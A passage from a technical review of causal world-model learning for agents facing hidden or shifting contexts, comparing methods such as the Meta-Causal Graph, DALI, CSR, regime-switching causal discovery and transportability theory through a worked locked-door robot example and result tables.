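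The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If half of the doors open away from the robot and half towards it, a push opens the first kind and closes the second. The two effects can cancel, so a correlation test finds no link in the pooled data. Rabel and Runge describe the general case, in which two regimes of similar size have correlations of opposite sign, and use it to argue for checking whether a link is uniform before testing whether it exists. A learner that missed the link this way would find fewer links after merging, so the penalty would favour the merger. A flexible predictor whose input shows which way the door opens would not miss the link.

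The assumption also leaves implicit a condition that Hwang and colleagues had to state. As the previous section explained, a group that covers only part of a context can need fewer links than the whole context, particularly if the variables are discrete. For instance, grouping Chemical's samples by the root's colour makes the root constant within each group, so no group needs an arrow from it. Zhao and colleagues' proof assumes this doesn't happen, since it gives every group the whole graph of each context the group has samples from. The proof therefore doesn't show that such groupings score worse than the true contexts.

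### Contexts that differ only in strength or sign

A door that opens away from the robot, one that opens towards it and one with a stiff hinge all have the same graph, so the definition puts them in one context. The theorems don't separate them either, because merging identical graphs adds no links. (In practice, splitting the doors by direction could save the arrow from the direction itself to the door, but the assumption about pooled data leaves such arrows out.)

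For planning, getting the direction of an effect wrong may matter more than expecting a link that is absent. A robot that wrongly expects a locked door to open wastes a push, while a robot that mistakes the direction produces the opposite of the result it planned. If both kinds of door share one graph, the predictor has to learn the two effects without help from the graph, as an ordinary world model would.

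Zhao and colleagues also prove that a context's graph, including the direction of its arrows, is uniquely determined if, for every arrow, at least one intervention sets exactly one of the two variables it joins. Setting each variable in turn meets this condition. The result matters only for links between variables at the same moment, which the model in their experiments doesn't use.

### How much the interventions helped

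Zhao and colleagues ran the Chemical and Magnetic tests described earlier, with eight runs each. The table gives the accuracy on clean nodes in Chemical for the full method, two reduced versions, and FCDL. FCDL has two columns because Zhao and colleagues, who presumably reran it, report lower figures than Hwang and colleagues originally published.

| Test | Full method | Without the link-test loss | Without "intervention verification" | FCDL, rerun | FCDL, original |
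|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-fork, two corrupted | 63.2% | 58.2% | 48.3% | 57.8% | 66.4% |
| Full-fork, four corrupted | 50.5% | 51.7% | 43.5% | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| Full-fork, six corrupted | 50.0% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| Full-chain, two corrupted | 52.0% | 47.8% | 50.4% | 50.7% | 60.3% |
| Full-chain, four corrupted | 49.8% | 46.2% | 50.6% | 48.8% | 56.6% |
| Full-chain, six corrupted | 49.7% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 48.1% | 53.3% |

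The full method beats the rerun of FCDL in all six tests, but not by much. The largest gap is in full-fork with two corrupted nodes, where the full method scores 63.2 ± 13.9 and the rerun scores 57.8 ± 9.9. With eight runs each, this difference of 5.4 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The other gaps are between 1 and 2.4 points. Several of the tests probably used the same trained models, so the six wins aren't independent. FCDL's original figures are higher than the full method's in five of the six tests.

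Results for the reduced versions are mixed. Removing the loss that uses Δ lowered accuracy in five tests and raised it slightly in full-fork with four corrupted nodes. The version without "intervention verification" did much worse than the full method in full-fork with two corrupted nodes, and slightly better in full-chain with four. It is unclear what this second version lacks. The label suggests the link test, but in their text Zhao and colleagues describe the second ablation as removing the curiosity reward.

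Rewards from planning show a similar pattern:

| Test | Full method | FCDL, rerun | FCDL, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-fork, two corrupted | 14.65 ± 2.75 | 13.98 ± 2.01 | 15.27 ± 2.53 |
| Full-chain, two corrupted | 13.82 ± 3.84 | 11.16 ± 3.50 | 13.36 ± 3.60 |
| Magnetic | 3.19 ± 0.14 | 2.77 ± 0.45 | 4.81 ± 3.01 |

The 0.42 lead over the rerun in Magnetic is about two and a half standard errors, so it is firmer than the lead in accuracy. The original 4.81 is higher still, but it varied widely between runs and may come from a different set-up. Zhao and colleagues mention corrupting the colours of the ball and box as well as the box's position, which would hide the context itself, whereas Hwang and colleagues only moved the box. Zhao and colleagues' list of Magnetic rewards also seems to mix two set-ups. Four of the earlier methods have new values there, and another four, including CDL,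 have exactly the values that Hwang and colleagues published. Comparing the dense network's 2.10 with CDL's 1.10 in that list therefore means little.

Neither Chemical nor Magnetic is a good test of what chosen interventions can add. In Chemical, every ordinary action sets a node's colour, so FCDL learned from interventions too. Both contexts are also easy to reach, since one random action in fifty turns the root red. In Magnetic, the colours are fixed for the whole episode, so the agent can't move to another context. If the codes follow the colours, the curiosity reward as printed is also the same for every action. A fairer test would resemble the key-and-food layouts of Volodin and colleagues, where random behaviour rarely produces the informative situation.

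Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of codes from 2 to 16. With 2 codes, the model learned two distinct graphs, one for each context. With 4, it learned some near-duplicates and one rarely used graph. They report that performance drops when there are fewer codes than contexts, but Chemical has two contexts and they list no setting with fewer than 2 codes.

### States the agent cannot reach, and trials it cannot afford

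Like FCDL, the Meta-Causal Graph works only if the observed state determines the context, and choosing different interventions doesn't remove this requirement. If the bolt is inside the door, the robot may see that a push failed, but C has no memory to store the result.

Even if the agent can see the current context, it may be unable to bring about a different one. A robot without a key can't unlock a locked door. Zhao and colleagues describe this problem with two matrices of zeros and ones. F shows which states the agent can move to directly by setting the variables it controls, and T shows which state follows when the system then runs by itself. The agent can reach a state from z₀ if that state's entry in (TF)ᵏz₀ is nonzero for some number of rounds k.

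In their example, there are two switches, both off, and the agent can operate only the first. After each intervention, the system swaps the two settings. When the agent turns the first switch on, the swap turns the first off and the second on. The agent can then turn the first on again, so that both are on. The swap therefore lets the agent set the second switch indirectly.

The calculation requires a list of every state and of what follows each one, which an agent exploring an unknown world doesn't have. The list is also long in Chemical, which has 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) states, so each table would have about 10¹⁴ entries. Zhao and colleagues leave open how unreachable states affect the accuracy of the learned graphs.

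Their notation do(X_i = x′) also assumes that the agent can set a variable directly. The agent can do this in Chemical, but to open a door, a robot has to find a series of movements that works. Lansdell studied this difficulty in a simulated escape room with three buttons, one of which opens the door. The agent first watches for 20 steps while an object bounces around and sometimes hits the right button. It then has 10 steps to press that button and reach the door, which is too few to try all three. The agent learned to do this after about 200,000 trials, although the room is only a five-by-five grid.

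Trials can also reduce what the robot earns in the short term, which the curiosity reward ignores. Suppose the robot enters a corridor whose doors all have a visible but unfamiliar type of lock. Either each push opens a door of this type with probability 0.9, or pushing never works, and the two cases are equally likely. As before, an open door is worth 1 and a call for help 0.6. Pushing the first door earns 0.45 on average, 0.15 less than calling. With probability 0.45 it opens, and the robot can then earn 0.9 instead of 0.6 at each later door, so the trial adds an average of 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 per later door. The trial is therefore worthwhile if there are at least two more doors, but not if there is only one. Zhao and colleagues name exploration on a limited budget as future work.

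## Inferring a context that the current observation does not show

If the bolt is inside the door, a locked door and an unlocked one look the same. A map from the observed state to the context, such as the one in the Meta-Causal Graph of Zhao and colleagues, therefore gives the same output for both. The robot can still learn about the lock by pushing the door, if it remembers the result and gives it the right weight.

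### Updating a belief about the lock

As before, 20% of the doors are locked by day, and a push opens an unlocked door with probability 0.9. Suppose the robot pushes and the door stays shut. Either the door is locked, which has probability 0.2, or it is unlocked and stuck, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. By Bayes' rule,

P(locked | one failure) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 0.71.

After a second failure, the probability that the door is locked rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1²) = 0.96. If the door opens at any point, that probability drops to zero.

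If the robot has two attempts at each door instead of one, and its first push fails, a second push will work with probability 0.29 × 0.9 = 0.26. Calling for help is worth 0.6, so the robot should call. A model that uses only the visible state still predicts a 0.72 probability of success for a push, so the robot pushes again.

At night, when 80% of the doors are locked, this memory matters more. A robot that still assumes daytime conditions pushes first, fails 82% of the time and then calls. Its average reward is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.67, as much as it could earn if it knew it was night. A robot without memory pushes twice and earns 0.20.

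### What a trial push is worth

By day, the plan "push, then call if that fails" is worth 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.89. Pushing twice regardless is worth 0.79, and calling straight away is worth 0.6. The 0.10 difference between the first two plans is the value of what the robot learns from the first push. This information helps only if the push fails, in which case the robot gains 0.6 − 0.26 = 0.34 by calling instead of pushing again.

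The answer changes if the robot can call for help after any number of pushes. A second push then only delays the call, and is worth 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.70, which is more than 0.6. Each push gains 0.4 times its chance of opening the door, minus a penalty for the time it takes. Before the penalty, the gain is 0.29 for the first push, 0.10 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The robot should therefore push twice before calling if the penalty is 0.05 per push, but only once if it is 0.15.

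### Beliefs about the door and the hour together

So far the robot has started from a fixed share of locked doors. If it doesn't know the hour, it has to work out whether it is day or night as well as whether this door is locked. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, treat the general problem. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state and so acts on a belief about it. Ceriscioli and Mohan call a setting such as day or night a domain, and their agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over states s and domains σ. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

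b′(s′, σ) = P(o′ | s′) · Σₛ b(s, σ) P(s′ | s, a; σ) / P(o′ | a, b).

The agent moves its old belief forward by the rules of each domain, keeps the part that fits the observation, and rescales the total to 1. If day and night are equally likely at first, a single failed push changes the belief as follows:

| | Before the push | After a failed push |
|---|---|---|
| Day, locked | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Day, unlocked | 0.40 | 0.07 |
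| Night, locked | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Night, unlocked | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Night is now 75% likely, and the robot keeps this belief when it reaches the next door. Before the first push, it expected a push to work with probability 0.45. At the second door, it expects 0.32 if the first push failed and 0.61 if it succeeded. With a penalty of 0.15 per push, trying a door is worthwhile only if the probability of success is above 0.375. So after a failure at the first door, the robot should call at the second without trying it, at least if no more doors follow.

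In an ordinary POMDP, there are infinitely many beliefs, but the shape of the value function, which gives the best achievable expected reward for each belief, makes planning manageable. Suppose an agent makes a single attempt at one door, which is locked with probability q. A push has an expected reward of 0.9(1 − q), and a call has an expected reward of 0.6. Both are straight lines when plotted against q, and the value function is the higher of the two at each point. It slopes down until q = 1/3 and is flat from there on.

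Longer plans behave in the same way. The value of a fixed plan is linear in the belief because it is the average of the plan's values in the possible states, weighted by the belief. The value of the best plan at each belief is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it consists of flat pieces and never bends downwards. A planner can therefore store each useful plan's values in the possible states as a list, called an α-vector, and compare plans at any belief with a weighted sum.

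Uncertainty about the dynamics can destroy this shape. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the shape is preserved if each possible shift is an intervention on a known causal model and the agent has a probability for each shift. In effect, the domain becomes another hidden part of the state, so existing planners based on α-vectors still apply.

Planning can still take a lot of computation. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 plans of one step, 8 of two steps, 128 of three and 32,768 of four, though a planner can discard those that are never the best. If the domains form a continuous range, each α-vector becomes a function over that range. The result covers only a finite number of steps, and Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments.

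The agent can find out which mechanism has changed, but only among the shifts on its list. Each shift is a table of probabilities for replacing one value of a variable with another. For nightfall, the table could turn "unlocked" into "locked" with probability 0.75, which raises the share of locked doors from 0.2 to 0.8. Swapping the two values outright also gives 0.8, so the agent may be unable to identify the shift even if it knows the distributions before and after it exactly. A table that turns every "open" into "closed" stops a push from opening the door. Because the same table applies whatever the values of the variable's parents, such a shift can switch off a causal link but cannot create one that the original model lacks.

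### Learning the update from sequences

A learned world model usually has no list of domains and is not given the rate at which doors stick. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives the usual form of such a model as P(next observation | history, action). The agent's uncertainty about the state and the environment is implicit in this single prediction.

Ordinary training can produce the right update. Suppose the robot visits 1,000 doors by day and pushes again whenever the first push fails. About 280 first pushes fail, 200 at locked doors and 80 at stuck ones, and 72 of the second pushes succeed. A network that takes the earlier push as input and fits these frequencies will predict that a push after a failure succeeds with probability 72/280, or about 0.26, even though none of its variables stands for a lock.

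This depends on who pushed the doors in the training logs. The caretaker in the earlier example pushes only unlocked doors, so every failure in the caretaker's logs is a stuck door, and the next push works 90% of the time. However good its memory is, a model trained on those logs predicts a 0.9 chance of success after any number of failures, so the robot will keep pushing a locked door.

### DALI: a separate network for the context

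DreamerV3, an agent that learns its behaviour from rollouts of its own world model, keeps a running summary of the past. In principle this summary can hold evidence about a hidden context, but its size is fixed, and object motion and noise also take up space in it. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (NeurIPS 2025) introduced DALI, which uses a separate network to infer the context.

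This network, the context encoder, reads the last K observations and actions and outputs a short vector z. A second network, f, has to predict the next observation from the current observation, the action and z. Both train on the squared error

‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ, zₜ)‖².

If gravity differs between episodes and the current observation doesn't show it, f can predict a falling ball well only if z contains information about gravity. Nobody has to label the context. One version of DALI adds a second loss, which requires z and Dreamer's encoding of the current observation to be roughly recoverable from each other. This keeps z from shrinking to a constant.

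DALI can then use z in two ways. In "shallow" integration, Dreamer encodes z together with the observation and is otherwise unchanged. In "deep" integration, z is instead an input to the running summary, the reward prediction and the networks that choose and evaluate actions, and it affects the encoding of the observation only through the running summary. All the published scores come from the shallow form, which did well throughout.

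A theorem supports the short window. It assumes that contexts vary continuously, that a small change of context changes behaviour only a little, that observations far apart in time are nearly independent, and that the agent explores enough to make contexts distinguishable. Under these assumptions, a few dozen steps contain nearly all the available information about the context, so the encoder needs far less data than a network that processes whole episodes of perhaps 1,000 steps. The assumptions suit gravity better than locks, because a lock has two settings with very different consequences, and a failed push remains good evidence long after it has dropped out of the window. DALI also assumes that the context stays fixed for a whole episode, so it does not cover a caretaker who locks doors during the robot's round.

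*PhysiCalWorld* (2026) describes a related system that must explore before it can infer the context. In a separate first phase, the system takes random or playful actions, and an encoder uses the results to compute a single descriptor of the scene's physics. The actions must involve contact with something, because movements without contact provide no information about the dynamics. The system can then keep the descriptor as long as the physics stays the same. Like DALI's z, the descriptor is a summary vector, and neither system outputs a list of active links.

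### How DALI did in unfamiliar contexts

The experiments used two simulated tasks, swinging a ball on a string into a cup and making a two-legged walker walk. Gravity varied between 4.9 and 14.7 in training and went as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6 in the test. The test also used string lengths in the first task and actuator strengths in the second that were outside the training range. The comparison included ordinary Dreamer trained on the same varied contexts, and two versions that received the true context values. The table gives scores for contexts outside the training range, averaged over the middle half of the results. Dreamer's scores are calculated from DALI's reported percentage gains.

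| Task and input | Dreamer, context hidden | True context, shallow | True context, deep | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, sensor readings | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball in cup, images | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, sensor readings | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The largest gain, 96.4%, is in the second row, where the score rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Inside the training range, all methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on the ball task. The runs also varied a good deal. On the ball task, a random DALI run beat a random run of ordinary Dreamer only a little more than 60% of the time. The table uses the version of DALI that did better on each task, with the extra loss for the ball and without it for the walker. With images of the walker, the shallow model that received the true context scored higher, at 0.78 against 0.76.

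It is surprising that an inferred context can beat the true one. DALI's developers suggest that a model given exact values overfits to those it has seen. If so, the advantage comes from how the network handles unfamiliar values and is little evidence of how well the encoder detects contexts. A lock has only two settings, and both can occur in training, so it is closer to the cases inside the training range, where DALI had little or no advantage.

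To find out what z contains, the developers changed one of its eight numbers at a time and trained a classifier to tell the resulting rollouts from the originals. They then picked the number for which the classifier did best. Changing that number made the imagined ball behave as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger. This combined effect is physically plausible because the speed of a pendulum's swing depends on the ratio of gravity to length, so a model that only has to predict the swing has little need to separate them. But it also means that a user cannot tell from z which physical property has changed, let alone which causal link.

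### Giving the model the true context

Prasanna and colleagues had earlier studied the simpler case in which the agent receives the context as an input. They compared four agents. The first trained in a single default context, and the second trained in many contexts without being told which one it was in. The third had the context appended to its observations. The fourth, their contextual recurrent state-space model (cRSSM), feeds the context into every step of the rollout and into the choice of actions. The difference between the last two matters for planning because a rollout contains no new observations, so the third agent has to remember the context while it imagines.

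These are their scores outside the training range, where 1 is the performance of an expert trained for the context in question and 0 that of random actions:

| Task, input and what varied | One context in training | Hidden | Appended | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart, images, pole length | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Pole on cart, images, length and gravity | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
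| Walker, readings, actuator strength | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Walker, readings, strength and gravity | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Walker, images, strength and gravity | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The explicit context helped most with the pole, but in the fourth row the agent without it did best. Training in varied contexts helped in every row, and it made more difference than the explicit context did for the walker with both properties varying.

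The first row also shows how hard it is to test context inference with such tasks. The pole is visible in the image, so its length is not hidden. The agent without an explicit context scored 1.00 for pole lengths inside the training range and 0.17 outside it. It could see the length in both cases but had never learned to balance poles outside that range. When Prasanna and colleagues had the models redraw poles longer or shorter than any in training, the agent with the appended context drew the nearest familiar length, while cRSSM at least changed the length in the right direction.

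Like DALI, cRSSM works with numbers that describe a context and has no causal graph. It cannot show which links changed.

### Has a known quantity changed, or is a variable missing?

A vector such as z can describe only the kinds of variation that occurred in training. If the robot moves to a building with keypads, re-estimating the share of locked doors won't help much, because the model has no variable for the code. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents CSR, a system that tries to detect whether a change is of a new kind. CSR learns state variables from images, along with masks of zeros and ones that determine which variables influence which. It also has a "change factor" θ for each task, with separate masks that determine which parts of the model θ affects.

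When a new task arrives, CSR first freezes everything except θ and fits θ to data from the task. If the prediction error falls below a threshold, CSR treats the change as a distribution shift and keeps its policy, with the new θ as an input. Otherwise it adds state variables and trains them along with the corresponding new parts of the policy. A penalty on the masks then removes variables that the task doesn't need. The threshold is the model's final prediction error on the original task, so nobody has to set it by hand.

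This rule can give the wrong answer when outcomes are random. Suppose CSR predicts only whether a pushed door opens and cannot observe the lock. By day, its smallest possible squared error is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20. In a building with half the doors unlocked, the smallest error is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25, so CSR would add new variables although only the share of locked doors has changed. At night, the smallest error is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.15, and CSR would correctly report a distribution shift.

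Yang and colleagues tested CSR on four successive versions of the pole-and-cart task. The second version changed mass and gravity, the third introduced friction, and the fourth allowed new actions. CSR reached the maximum score of 500 on all four. On the last three, AdaRL, an earlier method that adapts to new tasks but never adds variables, scored 468, 410 and 408, and Dreamer scored 398, 312 and 356. CSR needed 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 steps of new data for those three, compared with 50,000 for the original task. CSR also had the highest average in all five Atari games they chose, and removing the masks made it worse.

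These scores are not comparable with DALI's, because DALI gets no training in the new context. The friction in the third task was also visible as coloured sections of track. CSR comes closer than DALI to locating a change, since its masks show which learned variables θ affects, and setting θ to zero switches off the related links. Yang and colleagues prove that θ is identifiable only when the state changes linearly. CSR also constructs its variables from images, so someone still has to work out which one represents the door. Both θ and the masks stay constant within a task, so CSR cannot represent locks that differ from door to door unless it tracks each lock as part of the state.

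### Recovering the graphs from an unlabelled record

Research on causal discovery in time series aims to recover the causal graphs themselves, usually from passive records and without an agent. The unlabelled context is typically a regime that lasts for some time. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) treats the regime as an unobserved confounder that influences every variable.

The requirement that a regime last for a while, discussed earlier, applies beyond Rabel and Runge's method. They prove that if the order of the data carries no information, the data do not in general determine whether a link switches. For example, suppose a record lists pushes on doors in random order, without identifying the doors, and 72% of the pushes succeed. The doors could be a mixture of locked and unlocked ones, or they could all be alike. Only repeated failures at the same door could distinguish the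 two cases.

An assumption about how regimes follow one another lets a learner identify much more. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane, 2026) proves that both the regimes and the causal graph of each are identifiable when the regimes depend on one another over time and the noise belongs to a certain broad family. The result allows nonlinear effects and effects within a single time step, but it does not name the regimes. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) proves a similar result in which the graphs are determined up to a reordering of the regimes and variables, so a learner would find "regime 1" and "regime 2" without knowing which one is "locked".

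Regime-PCMCI, an established method, sorts the data into regimes, finds a causal graph for each, uses the graphs to improve the sorting, and repeats. In Rabel and Runge's experiments, it got worse at identifying the changing links as the amount of data grew. They attribute this to the sorting, which is never perfect, so some moments when a link is active end up in the regime without it. The statistical test misses these moments when there is little data, but it becomes more sensitive as data is added. If the sorting doesn't improve quickly enough to keep up, the test detects a link in that regime that isn't there.

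Inference also becomes harder as the number of regimes grows. If ten links switch on and off independently, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regimes, and most will have few data points. Regime-PCMCI stopped converging at around three independently changing links.

Rabel and Runge therefore leave the sorting until later. They run a standard causal discovery algorithm but replace its yes-or-no test of dependence with the three-way test described earlier, whose third possible result is that a dependence exists only some of the time. In the first round, the algorithm treats that result as "dependent", which gives the global graph. It then determines which combinations of the switching dependences occur and runs again for each combination, with those results fixed. Two rounds are usually enough.

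The middle step is necessary because one switching link can make several dependences switch. Suppose a button opens a door and lights a lamp, but a lock sometimes stops the door from opening. The door opens when the lamp lights only while the door is unlocked. The lock therefore switches two dependences, button–door and door–lamp, by switching one link, from button to door. The algorithm has to detect that the two dependences always switch together, which means there are two contexts rather than four.

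Of the methods in this section, this one shows most directly which links changed. It outputs a set of graphs with the changing links marked. Finding out when each graph applied takes a further step, so a robot using the method would still need to estimate the current regime. The method also ignores changes in the strength of a link, and its main advantages appear only with about 1,000 data points or more. Rabel and Runge have tested it on synthetic data with linear relationships, but not yet on real data. In time series, its global graph got worse with more data, for reasons they could not fully explain. They advise running an ordinary algorithm alongside it as a check.

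### Contexts that the system itself causes

Rabel and Runge designed their method for contexts that come from outside, such as the hour of the day, but a push can also change the lock. Suppose a failed push has a 50% chance of jamming an unlocked door, which then counts as locked. Half of the 0.08 probability of an unlocked, stuck door then moves to the locked state, so after one failure the door is locked with probability (0.2 + 0.04) / 0.28 = 0.86 instead of 0.71. A second push is worth 0.13 instead of 0.26. The joint update of Ceriscioli and Mohan covers this case without modification because it lets the next state depend on the action. However, the robot must know about the jamming, and a trial push can now do harm as well as provide information.

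With a context of this kind, a method that has to discover the graph runs into the problem described earlier with rain and evaporation. Sorting the data by context can create false links, but pooling all the data doesn't show which links belong to which context.

For each test, Günther and colleagues' algorithm uses all the data where that is consistent and data from a single context elsewhere. It runs only one test for each set of variables held constant, because running every test both ways would add many more tests on smaller samples, and so more errors. Under their assumptions, the algorithm finds which links are present in each context, though not always their direction.

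The method from Günther and colleagues needs the context as a recorded variable. They suggest that a regime-detection method could supply it, but such a method can sort observations into the wrong contexts. They leave time series to future work. If a robot pushes doors whose hidden locks respond to pushing, the context is unrecorded and also depends on the robot's actions. Neither Günther and colleagues nor Rabel and Runge offer a tested method for that combination.

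### What makes the graph switch

The meta-causal models of Willig and colleagues are meant to describe why one causal graph gives way to another, which a list of graphs, even with dates, doesn't explain. Each model is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. Each state is an entire causal graph with typed links, and the rule determines the next graph from the current graph and the conditions in the environment. For a door, the machine would have one graph with an active link from push to door and one without it, and turning the key would switch the machine from one to the other.

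This makes it possible to ask what causes a link. If one person follows another through a building, the leader's position causes the follower's position. But the link exists only because the follower has decided to follow, and Willig and colleagues count that decision as the root cause at the higher level. They apply the same reasoning to the door with two locks. Opening one lock has no visible effect, but in their description it changes the graph by removing one of the mechanisms that hold the door shut.

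A switch may also persist without an outside variable to maintain it. In one model of stress, a person's stress level feeds back on itself through a single fixed equation. Without outside pressure, a level of 0.2 falls to almost 0 in one step, and a level of 0.8 rises to 0.98. One step of maximum pressure raises the level from 0.2 to 0.93, and it stays high after the pressure ends. Two people under the same pressure today can therefore be in different states because of what happened to them earlier, so an agent could not infer the context from present outside conditions alone.

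Learning such a machine from data is still far off. Willig and colleagues attempted only the first step, counting the linear rules that connect two variables when the data points aren't labelled by rule. Their algorithm alternates between assigning points to rules and refitting the rules, and it gives no answer if the leftover noise doesn't have the expected shape. They tested it on 100 data sets for each number of rules, with 500 points per rule. With two equally common rules, it gave an answer for 59 data sets and was right for 54. With four, it gave an answer for 8 and was right for 7. Recovering full graphs would require finding every variable's parents, the equations and the assignment of data points all at once, and Willig and colleagues know of no feasible way to do this without further assumptions.

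## What can be guaranteed in contexts never seen in training

A robot that remembers its failed pushes can infer that a door is locked, but only if its training included locked doors. In use, it will also meet conditions that its training lacked. "Unseen context" covers three such situations, and a causal graph helps much more in some than in others.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

In the mildest case, the context is familiar but a variable takes a new value, as in FCDL's tests in Chemical and Magnetic. The correct local graph keeps new values of irrelevant variables, such as a clock, from affecting the prediction, but it doesn't determine the effect of new values of variables with an arrow to the one being predicted. If the robot pushes an unlocked door four times as hard as it ever did in training, the graph shows that force matters, but not whether the door will open or come off its hinges.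 Predicting that requires an assumption about the form of the equation relating force to the outcome.

In other cases, familiar mechanisms occur with new frequencies or in new combinations. Nightfall, for example, changes only the share of unlocked doors, so a model that stores this share separately from the effect of a push only has to replace that number. New combinations are just as easy if the mechanisms act on different variables. A robot that has seen locked doors and broken lamp switches, but never both in the same room, can predict the door and the lamp separately. If the mechanisms act on the same variable, the graph isn't enough to predict their combined effect. Suppose a push opens a stiff door 50% of the time and a damp door 60% of the time, and no door in training was both stiff and damp. The chance for a stiff, damp door might still be 50%, or close to zero.

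The hardest case is a mechanism the robot has never seen, such as a keypad that holds a door shut until someone enters a code. If the robot knows that the keypad acts only on the door, its predictions about everything that doesn't depend on the door remain valid. It has no guarantee about the door itself without a trial. If a push might work as usual or might never work, then by the earlier calculation no learner can bring its worst-case regret below 0.2.

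### Keeping only the relations that held everywhere

Invariance methods prepare a model for new contexts by discarding whatever varied among the old ones. The best-known is invariant causal prediction, which looks for variables that predict a target in the same way across several environments. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this should find causes because the relation between a target and its direct causes stays the same under any intervention except one on the target itself.

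Suppose the robot trains in one building where 80% of the doors are unlocked and in another where 60% are. It pushes at random, equally often in each, and its records don't show whether a door was locked. Because a push works with probability 0.72 in the first building and 0.54 in the second, an invariance method drops the relation between pushing and opening. A call for help works in both buildings, so a robot that relies only on invariant relations always calls. A robot with an ordinary model pools the data, estimates that a push works with probability 0.63, and always pushes.

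If the records do include whether each door is locked, the method keeps push and lock as joint predictors, because a push has the same effect in both buildings given the lock's state. The robot then pushes only the unlocked doors.

| Policy | 80% unlocked | 60% unlocked | 20% unlocked (night, unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push (pooled data) | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Always call (invariant relations, lock not recorded) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
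| Push only if unlocked (lock recorded) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Always calling loses 0.24 per door where most doors are unlocked, but only 0.06 at night. It is the better policy if the robot can't see the lock and has no good reason to believe that more than two thirds of the doors are unlocked.

Always calling can also be better when the robot sees the lock but sometimes misreads it. If the robot misreads a share e of the locks, its average reward at night is 0.66 − 0.54e, which falls below the 0.6 from calling once it misreads more than one lock in nine. By day its reward is 0.84 − 0.36e, so it would earn 0.66 even if it misread half the locks. Calling also earns more than pushing apparently unlocked doors if an unfamiliar mechanism holds more than a third of them shut.

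The 0.6 is not certain either. Calls for help worked in two buildings, but a robot that always calls earns nothing if nobody answers at night.

Tomar and colleagues apply invariance to world models one variable at a time. For each variable, they group together all states that give the same probabilities for its next value, and they prove that the variable's parents, meaning the variables that directly affect it, contain enough information to form these groups. In their example, three variables each take one of 21 values and depend only on their own previous value. A model of the whole state has to learn about 21³ = 9,261 states for each action, while separate models need only 3 × 21 = 63 entries. The separate models can also make predictions for a combination of values that never occurred in training, as long as each value in it did. In a simulation, their estimates approached the true probability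 faster and more steadily than those of the whole-state model.

Their guarantees don't extend to hidden locks. Their environments differ only in the agent's policy, and the theory excludes any change to the mechanism of the variable being predicted. Locking a door is such a change if the records leave out the lock. Their bound on the value of a plan also requires the training data to include, with some minimum frequency, every state and action that the agent could reach. The bound therefore doesn't cover pushes at locked doors if the data contain none, even where the separate predictions happen to be right.

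### Marking which mechanisms may differ

Invariance methods discard a whole relation if any part of it varies. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl's transportability theory keeps the parts that still hold. The user draws a causal graph and marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the old and new settings. The theory then determines whether a prediction for the new setting follows from the old data and whatever the user can measure there.

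For the door, the graph has arrows from push and lock to the door's position. Between day and night, only the share of locked doors changes, so the marker points to the lock. The chance that a push works at night is then

P_night(open | do(push)) = Σ P_day(open | do(push), lock) × P_night(lock),

where the sum is over locked and unlocked. The first factor comes from daytime pushes and the second from counting locks at night. The result is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.18, and the robot gets it without pushing a single door at night. Daytime logs from the caretaker who sometimes pushes locked doors by mistake would do as well, provided they record the lock. It doesn't matter that the caretaker chose the doors differently, because do(push) replaces that choice.

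Now suppose that damp night air may also make the doors stick, so a second marker points to the door. The figure of 0.9 and the prediction no longer carry over, but the decision still does if locked doors never open. At most 20% of pushes can then work, so the robot should call, however damp it is. In a damp building with 80% of the doors unlocked, the chance that a push works could be anything from 0 to 0.8, so the robot would have to try some doors.

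The user has to supply the markers, which is a serious weakness when the context is hidden. If a marker is missing, the formula gives a precise but wrong answer.

Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that transportability theory assumes everything known in advance takes the form of constraints on a causal graph. Deep learning systems can exploit other regularities, which might be enough for good decisions in a new setting, so the theory doesn't show that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with new conditions.

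### Whether robust behaviour requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt prove that it does, if the agent copes with enough different shifts. In their set-up, an agent makes a decision, and its reward depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. A shift changes how some of these variables behave. It can fix a variable at one value, add a constant to it, swap true and false, or choose at random among such changes. The agent learns which shift has occurred and responds with a policy. They prove three theorems:

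- **Optimal agents.** If the agent's policy is optimal under every shift of this kind, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the reward.
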